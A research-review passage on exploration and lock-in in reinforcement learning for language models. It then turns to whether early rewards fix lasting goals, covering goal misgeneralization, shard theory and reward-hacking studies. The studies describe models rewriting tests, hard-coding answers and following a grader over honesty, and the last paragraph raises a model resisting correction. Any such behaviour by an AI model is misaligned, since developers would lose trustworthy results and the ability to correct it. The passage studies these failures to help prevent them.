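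Raising entropy indiscriminately can hurt performance. In a control experiment, Yu and colleagues raised entropy this way to the same level that weaker advantages for correct answers had produced. Performance fell and the model became repetitive.

### Does early exploration have a lasting effect?

In *Reward Budgeting Reduces Premature Convergence in Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning*, Jia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) compared ordinary GRPO with two ways of encouraging entropy early in training. They trained the language model Qwen3-8B three times, for 1,000 steps each. The first run used ordinary GRPO throughout. For the first 500 steps, the second run added 0.01 times the model's entropy to the training objective, and the third added 0.01 times each answer's entropy to that answer's reward. Both then switched to ordinary GRPO for the last 500 steps.

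Both bonuses raised entropy, but neither improved final accuracy. Once the bonuses stopped, entropy and accuracy moved back towards those of the ordinary run, and for a while the two runs that had explored more were less accurate than it.

If lucky early answers had locked the ordinary run into a poor strategy, 500 steps of more varied sampling should have given the other two runs a chance to avoid it. The result is therefore evidence against early lock-in as the reason this model stopped improving. But there were only three runs, and a bonus for token entropy may vary the wording of answers more than the methods behind them. The experiment also doesn't show what a permanent bonus would do. *CE-GPPO* (2025) found that high entropy helped early in training if it then declined gradually.

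A more detailed study suggests that entropy is the wrong target. In *Not All Entropy Is Equal*, Yu, Li and Wu (2026) trained models with 3 and 7 billion parameters using six methods and grouped the correct answers by solution strategy. They then calculated an effective number of strategies, which is 2 when a model uses two strategies equally often and about 1.4 when the split is 90–10.

Every method narrowed the models' range of strategies slightly, leaving between 84% and almost 100% of the effective number they had started with. GTPO kept the fewest strategies and had driven entropy almost to zero a quarter of the way through training. It still scored 71.0% on MATH-500 with the larger model, against 71.8% for GRPO, but its pass@64 was 89.6%, against 93.0%. Across methods, models that kept more strategies tended to have a higher pass@64, while entropy didn't reliably predict accuracy. Wrong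 answers also had higher token entropy than correct ones in all twelve trained models, and the difference was clear in ten, so a remedy that preserves entropy may mostly preserve uncertainty about wrong answers. Each setting was run with only one seed, so we can't tell whether chance decided which strategies survived.

One of these runs also shows how entropy control can fail. With Clip-Cov, the larger model's accuracy on MATH-500 fell from 60.8% at step 3,600 to 0.2% at step 4,000. Its answers had grown to the maximum length and almost never ended in the required format. Nearly every answer then failed, so most groups gave the model nothing to learn from, and it didn't recover.

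### Moving the reference model

Many methods also penalise a language model for moving away from a reference model, usually a copy of itself from before training. Jia and colleagues write the policy that such training aims for as

π*(answer) ∝ π_ref(answer) × e^(r/β)

where π_ref is the reference model's probability, r is the reward and β is the strength of the penalty. Two correct answers have the same r, so their ratio in the ideal policy is the same as in the reference model. The penalty therefore protects equally good strategies from drifting apart, but it also holds back useful change.

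The survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024, since updated) reports that training with a fixed reference stalls after a few hundred steps because the accumulated penalty outweighs the reward. ProRL, the study of very long training runs, periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the model and clears the optimiser's memory of past updates.

Replacing the reference model gives the trained model room to keep learning, but it makes any drift up to that point the new standard. If a model began with an even split between algebra and geometry and has reached 75–25, the penalty now pulls it towards 75–25 instead of back towards even. The gains from replacement alone are also hard to judge, because *Scaling Up RL* (2025) combined it with wider clipping and with skipping prompts that the model always or never solves. In Jia and colleagues' experiments, removing the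 penalty raised GRPO's average score only from 59.9% to 60.3%.

### Learning less from routine successes

Training can also optimize pass@k directly. If a model solves a problem with probability p, its pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. For k = 8, a small increase in p raises pass@8 by 3.8 times that amount when p is 0.1, but by only 0.06 times that amount when p is 0.5. The model therefore learns mainly from problems it rarely solves.

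The advantage of an answer is then the chance that a random set of k answers from the group contains a success if the set includes that answer, minus the chance if it doesn't. Reward budgeting, Jia and colleagues' own remedy, has a similar effect with simpler arithmetic. Each group with both correct and wrong answers has one unit of reward to share, so each of k correct answers gets 1/k. Subtracting the group's average leaves an advantage of 1/k − 1/G, where G is the size of the group. With eight answers, each correct one gets:

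| Correct answers | GRPO | Pass@4 training | Reward budgeting |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.65 | 1.00 | 0.88 |
| 4 | 1.00 | 0.03 | 0.13 |
| 7 | 0.38 | 0 | 0.02 |

Only comparisons within a column matter, because changing the learning rate can rescale the whole column. Under GRPO, a lone success counts 2.65 times as much as one of four successes. The ratio is 7 under reward budgeting and 35 under pass@4 training, so both remedies make learning more dependent on surprise. They slow commitment because they give less weight to routine successes, which cause most of the narrowing.

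Pass@4 training has an obvious price. Once five of the eight answers are correct, any four include a success, so every advantage is zero and the model has no reason to become more reliable. Reward budgeting avoids this. Jia and colleagues prove that, before clipping and for independent answers marked right or wrong, its average update with groups of eight maximises

pass@1 + pass@2/2 + pass@3/3 + … + pass@7/7

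so the model still gains something from making a good success rate better.

The choice of baseline matters for pass@k training, as it does for bandits. Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026) showed in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* that a leading method never gives an answer a negative advantage. In the first row of the table, it would give the correct answer 1 and each wrong answer 0, so it would directly reinforce the success without discouraging the failures. Subtracting a suitable baseline gives each wrong answer −0.14. In a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, subtracting the baseline reduced the variance of the updates by 77% on average. Adding it to the method improved pass@256 across five mathematics benchmarks by 2.4% for that model and 5.2% for Qwen2.5-Math-7B.

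Jia and colleagues added reward budgeting to six training methods. With every method, average accuracy on five benchmarks rose by 3.2 to 6.7 points for Qwen3-8B, and average pass@8 rose by 2.9 to 5.8 points for a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. With GRPO, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy rose from 59.9% to 66.5%. Entropy usually fell, so the gains didn't come from keeping the model's outputs random.

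All twelve comparisons show an improvement, which is encouraging, but each result comes from a single training run, and the largest gains are on very small tests. A ten-point gain on the AIME is three problems out of 30. The paper describes the Qwen scores as averages over eight answers per problem, but every AIME score corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30, which would be very unlikely for such averages. The scores may therefore be noisier than the description suggests.

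Gentler training can also simply be slower. In a separate test, Jia and colleagues varied how strongly rewards changed the model relative to the penalty for moving. The gentlest setting levelled off latest but reached the lowest accuracy. Faulty checkers are another danger. When the model hardly ever solves a problem, a lone "success" may well be a wrong answer that the checker accepted, and both remedies give it more weight relative to other successes. Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization, which favours rare correct answers within a group, has the same weakness.

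### Going back, or starting again

Sometimes the easiest remedy is to return to an earlier checkpoint, or saved copy of the model. In *Long-MDR*, Tai, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter model to research questions by searching the web and inspecting images. When entropy fell sharply and the reward stopped rising, they went back to the checkpoint from step 20. They restored both the model and the optimiser's memory, strengthened the entropy bonus and cut the learning rate by a quarter. Entropy eventually recovered, and the restarted run scored higher on validation questions than the original.

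This was one run with two continuations. Tai and colleagues didn't try restarting from the same checkpoint without the other changes, so new random samples alone might have been enough. The final validation score of 42.3% also came from a test that allowed 75 rounds of tool use. With 50 rounds, the model scored 35.7% on the same benchmark.

Rollback means repeating the discarded steps. Collecting data took about 25 minutes per step in this phase of training, so repeating five steps takes about two hours, plus the time for updates. Rollback also helps only if the checkpoint was saved before the problem began. A model that had already settled on a poor strategy by step 20 would still have it after the rollback.

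Running several seeds and keeping the best run is a cruder remedy, but it doesn't require knowing when the trouble began. If early luck traps 29% of greedy agents, as in the slot-machine example, three independent agents will all be trapped only about 2% of the time. In Mao and colleagues' experiment, runs with the same kinds of reward ended so far apart that choosing among them would have made a large difference.

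Training three seeds takes three times as much computation as training one, although researchers can abandon bad runs early. In Bu and colleagues' experiments, measurements at step 15,000 were a good predictor of failure by step 80,000, so stopping a failing run at that point would use less than a fifth of its full budget. Researchers also need to choose among the runs using validation problems separate from the final test, because the best of several noisy scores is usually partly due to luck.

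Running more seeds doesn't help when every run has the same problem. In Aphale and Liu's experiment, the length of the earlier fine-tuning mattered far more than the seed.

In the table below, "strong" means proofs or repeated experiments, and "weak" means very few runs.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent has almost stopped trying other options | Bad early results from a better option | Random choice, optimism or Thompson sampling | Strong for bandits |
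| The agent never finds a distant reward | Random moves rarely add up to a plan | Ensembles or curiosity bonuses | Good in some games and simple tasks; noise can mislead some bonuses |
| A fresh network learns from the agent's data, but the old one can't | Damage from earlier training | Resets | Strong for some control tasks |
| Pass@1 rises while pass@k falls | Routine successes crowd out rare ones | Pass@k training or more weight for rare correct answers | Moderate; few seeds |
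| Entropy collapses and accuracy levels off | Unclear; the model may simply have learned the task | Entropy bonus or wider clipping | Mixed; pass@k improves more reliably than accuracy |
| Accuracy levels off although the model could still improve | Too much learning from problems it mostly solves | Reward budgeting | Promising; one study without repeated runs |
| Progress stops suddenly after a good start | A recent collapse | Rollback | Weak; one run |
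| Runs that differ only in seed end far apart | Chance during training | Several seeds and separate validation | Strong that seeds matter; the benefit depends on the task |

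## Do early rewards also decide which goals a trained system keeps?

Two agents can earn the same reward in training and then behave quite differently in a new environment. They share a strategy, meaning how they get reward in training, but have different goals, meaning what they keep pursuing when circumstances change. "Goal" here describes a pattern in behaviour, whether or not the system has wishes.

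An agent that settles on a poor strategy because of early luck usually loses reward, so its developers can see that something is wrong, but if it settles on a poor goal, its training scores may still look perfect.

### A mouse, some cheese and a corner

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, trained a simulated mouse that gets a reward of 1 for reaching a piece of cheese in a maze. In most training mazes, the cheese is in the top-left corner, so "go to the cheese" and "go to the corner" earn almost the same reward. If the mouse learns to go to the corner and the cheese is then somewhere else, it navigates skilfully to the corner and may never reach the cheese. Researchers call this goal misgeneralization, which means that the agent keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

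If the cheese is away from the corner in 1% of training mazes, a mouse that always heads for the corner still succeeds at least 99% of the time. It therefore meets the criterion if training can stop anywhere within 1% of the best average reward. In two of the paper's three tasks, ordinary training on random mazes produced the wrong goal until the two goals differed in about 10% of the mazes. In the third task, 1% was enough.

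This failure doesn't need any luck, because every seed gets the same lopsided mix of mazes.

Learning from large errors can even help here. Some of the methods that Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested store mazes where the agent's estimated regret, its shortfall from the best possible result, is high. They return to these mazes often, much as prioritized replay returns to single steps with large errors. A mouse that seeks the corner has no regret when the cheese is there and a lot when it isn't, so training repeats the rare mazes that distinguish seeking the cheese from seeking the corner. On the cheese task, all these methods learned the right goal when only 1% of mazes distinguished the two goals.

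However, these methods depend on a good estimate of the best possible result. In a harder task with keys and chests, one method used the best score so far as its estimate and did worse than training on random mazes. Also, no method can select an informative maze if none is available.

### The claim of shard theory

Shard theory, which Quintin Pope and Alex Turner set out in 2022, gives early rewards a much larger role. It assumes that a reward strengthens whatever computations in the network led to it. If the same kind of success recurs, these computations become a "shard", a learned influence on decisions that is active only in certain situations. For example, a mouse that often finds cheese in corners might acquire a shard that draws it to corners.

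The shard then leads the mouse to more corners, so more of the mouse's rewards come from corners, and these strengthen the shard further. The same feedback loop traps a greedy agent at the slot machines, but here it affects motives. Pope and Turner expect a more capable system to also avoid experiences that it predicts would change its present motives. If they are right, developers could give a system good lasting motives by choosing its early rewards well.

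The theory is hard to test because it doesn't specify which parts of a network make up a shard or how quickly one should grow. Critics also doubt that early motives would survive the training that makes a system capable. For example, rewards for finding diamonds in a simple world might produce a simple machine that moves towards diamonds. To teach it to plan, developers would have to add harder tasks, whose rewards could promote goals unrelated to diamonds. A system that later resolves conflicts among its motives might also discard the ones its developers cared about.

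Another objection is that the human evidence for the theory may not apply to AI systems. People acquire lasting concern for others through something like reinforcement, but they grow up among people who are about as clever as they are and who often catch them cheating. If an AI system can fool its judges, their approval will reinforce the deception.

Turner has also argued that reward shapes a system without normally becoming its goal. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, found evidence that complicates this. They took several checkpoints from a run that trained OpenAI's o3 model for capabilities, without safety training. They fine-tuned one copy of each checkpoint on invented documents in which the grader, the program that assigns rewards, prefers one coding style and the developer prefers another. They fine-tuned a second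 copy on documents with the preferences swapped. If the first copy then used the style its documents said the grader prefers in 80% of its programs, and the second copy used that same style in 30%, the grader's influence would be 50 percentage points.

That influence tended to grow from the early checkpoints to the late ones, while the influence of other authorities stayed near zero. On a test where the model could finish a task only by breaking a promise, the late checkpoint's honesty also depended much more on what it believed the grader rewarded. This growing responsiveness to the grader doesn't fit well with the idea that early rewards settle a system's motives. A supporter of shard theory could reply that pleasing the grader is a shard too, formed because thinking about the grader had led to reward. That reply is reasonable, but it also shows how easily the theory can explain opposite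 results.

### Coloured shapes and the order of training

The closest direct test is Brown and Young (2026), *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*. Their agents trained for 3 million steps to reach one object, such as a red cross, in small mazes. The training objects came in three colours and four shapes. Twelve agents trained on one object each, and 96 copies of them then trained on a second object.

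After training, Brown and Young put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which it reached first, with 100 attempts for each of 276 pairs. Some objects had colours or shapes that no agent had seen before. The researchers converted the results into Elo scores, which are also used to rank chess players. An agent should choose an object with a 200-point lead about 76% of the time, and one with a 400-point lead about 91% of the time. The scores correctly predicted the favoured object in about 90% of the pairs left out of the calculation, excluding near-ties. So the agents had fairly consistent preferences, even though they had never had to choose between two rewarded objects in training. The researchers also averaged the scores of all objects that shared a feature, such as being red or being a cross, to get a score for that feature.

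Agents kept their early preferences after training on a second object. An agent trained on a blue diamond and then a red cross still strongly favoured blue objects and diamonds, as well as crosses. Across the agents trained in two stages, features found only in the first object scored much higher than they did in comparable agents never trained on them. Shapes generally had more influence than colours. Crosses had the most, and black, the colour of the maze walls, had the least.

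Reversing the training order made a large difference only when the two objects shared a feature. If an agent had already trained on another red shape, training on a red cross made it value red more, but it valued crosses much less than an agent trained only on the red cross. Agents often preferred crosses much more strongly when they trained on the red cross first.

Brown and Young's model explains why. An object's value is the sum of the values of its features, and training raises those values until the object reaches a target. Suppose the target is 2, all features start at 0, and all are equally easy to learn:

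| Training | Red | Cross | Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cross only | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Red diamond, then red cross | 1.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Red cross, then red diamond | 1.5 | 1 | 0.5 |

When the second stage begins, red already supplies half the target, so the new shape gets less of the credit. The gap between the target and the current value works like a prediction error. Psychologists have found a similar effect in animals. A rat that already expects food after a light learns little about a tone that later accompanies the light. In this case, learning from surprise favours what came first, because the early feature makes later rewards less surprising. A blue diamond and a red cross share neither colour nor shape, so the model gives the same result in either order.

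Order explained only a small part of the agents' preferences, though. The full model correctly predicted the favoured object in 87.7% of clear cases, compared with 87.1% for a version that left out order and 77.3% for one that used only the last object. Preferences therefore depended heavily on which objects an agent had trained on, and usually much less on which came first.

These experiments can't show what early luck does, because each training sequence had only one seed, and the researchers chose the first object and rewarded it by a consistent rule. The second stage also never penalized the old preference, because the first object was no longer in the maze in the runs behind these results. An agent can keep a preference for blue diamonds through 3 million steps without them and still drop it quickly once pursuing them lowers its reward.

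### Chance and the start of reward hacking

Language models can learn to get reward by exploiting a flaw in a test instead of doing the task, which is called reward hacking. Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*, studied when this becomes common during training. They trained two small Qwen models on programming problems in 325 runs with 33 different recipes, each a combination of settings such as the learning rate and the order of the problems. In most runs, the model could write its own test function, and the checker gave full reward to any program that passed it. The researchers defined the onset of hacking as the first step at which at least half of the answers were hacks.

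Onset varied considerably between runs that differed only by chance. For eight recipes with ten runs each, the researchers repeatedly split the runs into two groups of five and used the median onset in one group to predict the median in the other. The average error was 24%. It was 45% for a recipe that left the most hackable problems until last, and zero for one with a low learning rate, probably because those runs never reached the threshold.

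Sampling luck seems to cause much of this variation. Deng and colleagues built a simulator that tracks the probabilities of correct, hacking and other answers to each problem. Its only randomness is in which answers it draws, yet it reproduced the spread of onset times reasonably well. After fitting it to ten runs of the smaller model, they predicted the larger model's median onset with an average error of 11%.

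Models that hacked more before training didn't always have an earlier onset of hacking during training. Sampling more answers per problem could make the onset earlier, probably because larger groups are more likely to include rare hacks, as they are with rare correct methods.

Starting with easy problems also tended to make hacking start earlier. Deng and colleagues suggest that this order leaves the hard problems until late in training, when there are few correct answers to compete with the hacks. They used the simulator to choose four other orders that should delay hacking. In real training, hacking started 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones, and the model wrote slightly more correct programs before it started.

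Some problems seemed to make hacking spread to other problems. One of these was to count the ways to colour a grid, and a typical hack returned stored answers for three grid sizes and zero for all others. In the runs with this kind of loophole, such hard-coding was rare at first but eventually became dominant.

Chance therefore affects when hacking becomes dominant. Lock-in would require that chance also determines whether hacking becomes dominant at all, which these results don't establish. Delaying hacking can still be useful, because developers can stop training before it becomes dominant.

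### Habits planted before the first reward

A few bad examples before reinforcement learning can have a much larger effect than the random seed. In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) gave language models two files, one containing a number puzzle and the other containing the test that decided the reward. A model could solve the puzzle, change its numbers, or rewrite the test so that everything passed.

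Only two of eight models learned to hack when they went straight into reinforcement learning. The researchers then fine-tuned models on about 15,600 answers from OpenAI's o4-mini, which had sometimes cheated when it couldn't find a solution. They had kept every answer that passed the test, so about 1.2% of the examples were hacks. The fine-tuned models still almost never hacked before reinforcement learning, but within a few hundred updates, hacking rates in two of them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B, peaked at 80 to 90%. Llama-3.1-8B stayed near zero, and two smaller models stayed below 20%.

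Khalifa and colleagues varied the share of hacks in a fine-tuning set of 2,000 answers, using 5%, 10% or 20%. Three small models began hacking later with 5% than with the larger shares. Llama-3.2-3B ended up hacking about 80% of the time whatever the share. Qwen2.5-3B levelled off at about 19% with the smallest share and at roughly half with the larger ones.

Removing the bad examples had the clearest effect. Without them, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct hardly hacked at all, even though the reinforcement learning and the loophole were the same. It solved about 78% of the puzzles, more than with any other remedy the researchers tried.

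This habit also carried over to other programming tasks. Among Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct's answers that passed the visible tests on HumanEval, a standard set of coding problems, the share that cheated rose from 3% to 38%. The model had learned to cheat by rewriting tests, but on HumanEval it copied the expected results into its programs. It therefore seems more likely to have learned a goal of passing the tests than a single memorised trick, although both settings involve code.

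### When later training wins

Other effects of early training fade. OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* (March 2026) describes an attempt to influence a model's behaviour by adding training between pretraining and reinforcement learning. One copy of a model similar to o4-mini was trained on 230,000 documents about AI systems that behave well, a second on the same number about systems that behave badly, and a third on neither set. All three then received the same reasoning training and no safety training.

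On multiple-choice questions close to the documents, the copies still scored in the expected order, but the differences were small. They mostly disappeared in more realistic tests. In conversation, the copy that had read about good behaviour and the one that had read about bad behaviour scored about the same on most tests, and both did at least as well as the third. On tasks where the model acted as an agent, all three had similar average scores.

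This is good evidence that the effects of early training don't always last. But it covers one kind of fictional document, and the model learned from text, not from rewards for its own actions. In Countdown-Code, reinforcement learning kept rewarding the planted habit, whereas OpenAI's reasoning training probably did little to encourage either kind of behaviour described in the documents. Whether an early lesson lasts may depend mostly on whether later rewards support it.

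*Alignment by Socialization* (2026) shows that later rewards can quickly undo earlier learning when they oppose it. Small networks first learned rules of conduct from people and broke them less than 1% of the time. The researchers then rewarded only task completion. After five further encounters with each situation, the networks broke the rules more than 99% of the time. When a network also kept replaying all its earlier experience, violations stayed near zero in one version of the experiment and were about 12% in another.

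Learned hacking can also stay mostly within the kind of task where it was learned. Researchers trained two large open-weight models, GPT-OSS 120b and Kimi K2.5, on a varied set of flawed coding tasks. Both came to hack often and sometimes cheated on unfamiliar programming tasks. They hacked much less outside programming, and their scores on tests for sabotage, deception and other serious misbehaviour hardly changed. They often tried the first trick they came up with and then gave up, as if they had learned a set of useful tricks but no general drive for reward.

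That may understate the change. Højmark and colleagues tested two reward hackers that Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, had built from the same two models. In one test of coding style, the grader's influence on GPT-OSS rose from 33 to 86 percentage points, but its influence on Kimi rose far less.

### What developers can do about it

Developers have good reason to clean up examples and rewards before a long training run. In the Countdown-Code comparison, little changed except the bad examples, and hacking rates differed enormously. The evidence is narrow because it comes from one artificial puzzle and the comparison used one model. Penalising hacks during reinforcement learning brought the hacking rate below 20%, so developers can repair a bad start if they can detect the hacks.

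There is moderate evidence for using training order to delay hacking, and weak evidence for using it to shape goals. Brown and Young's results suggest that when a new goal shares a feature with an old one, the system may attach the reward to the shared feature, so developers should test the shared feature and the new one separately. The method in *SimHack* can compare problem orders with little compute, since the ten small runs behind its predictions use about as much as three runs of the larger model. For full-size language models, *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) has a suitable design. It compares five training paths, including two that differ only in the order of their last two stages.

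Strong evidence supports running several seeds to avoid false conclusions. Even five runs gave a poor estimate of when hacking would start. In *Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026), for example, swapping the last two training stages changed the result by 2.5 to 3.2 times the spread among three seeds. But the main comparison had only one run per order, and the extra seeds covered only one order, so the paper doesn't conclude that order caused the difference.

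Moderate evidence supports testing checkpoints during training. Such tests would catch the onset of hacking in *SimHack*, and they revealed the grader's growing influence in o3. But a behaviour test can miss differences that appear only with more training. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared models that followed instructions, refused harmful requests and performed tasks about equally well. Identical further training then changed their tendency to refuse by different amounts, because the last part of their pretraining had differed. Developers could therefore briefly train a copy of each checkpoint further and see what changes.

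These precautions don't assume that persistence is bad, and developers would often want more of it. *Reinforcement Learning Towards Broadly and Persistently Beneficial Models* (2026) describes a model that was rewarded for beneficial traits and then trained to give bad health advice. On three broader tests of alignment, the model without the beneficial training lost 0.36, 0.46 and 0.27 points. The beneficial training reduced the average loss by 0.26 points, to about 0.10. On health questions, it reduced the loss by only 0.07 points. The paper leaves open the possibility that large amounts of reinforcement learning may entrench some of this behaviour whatever the specific rewards.

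*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) cites other cases in which good behaviour survived. In one, the effects of training on documents about a model's principles persisted through later reinforcement learning for harmlessness. In another, the effects of training against scheming weakened only slightly. The paper leaves open whether the effects of such training generally survive.

A model that resists harmful fine-tuning might also resist its developers' attempts to correct a goal they got wrong. They could test this by training one copy of a checkpoint towards a harmful goal and another towards a corrected one, then comparing how much training each change takes.
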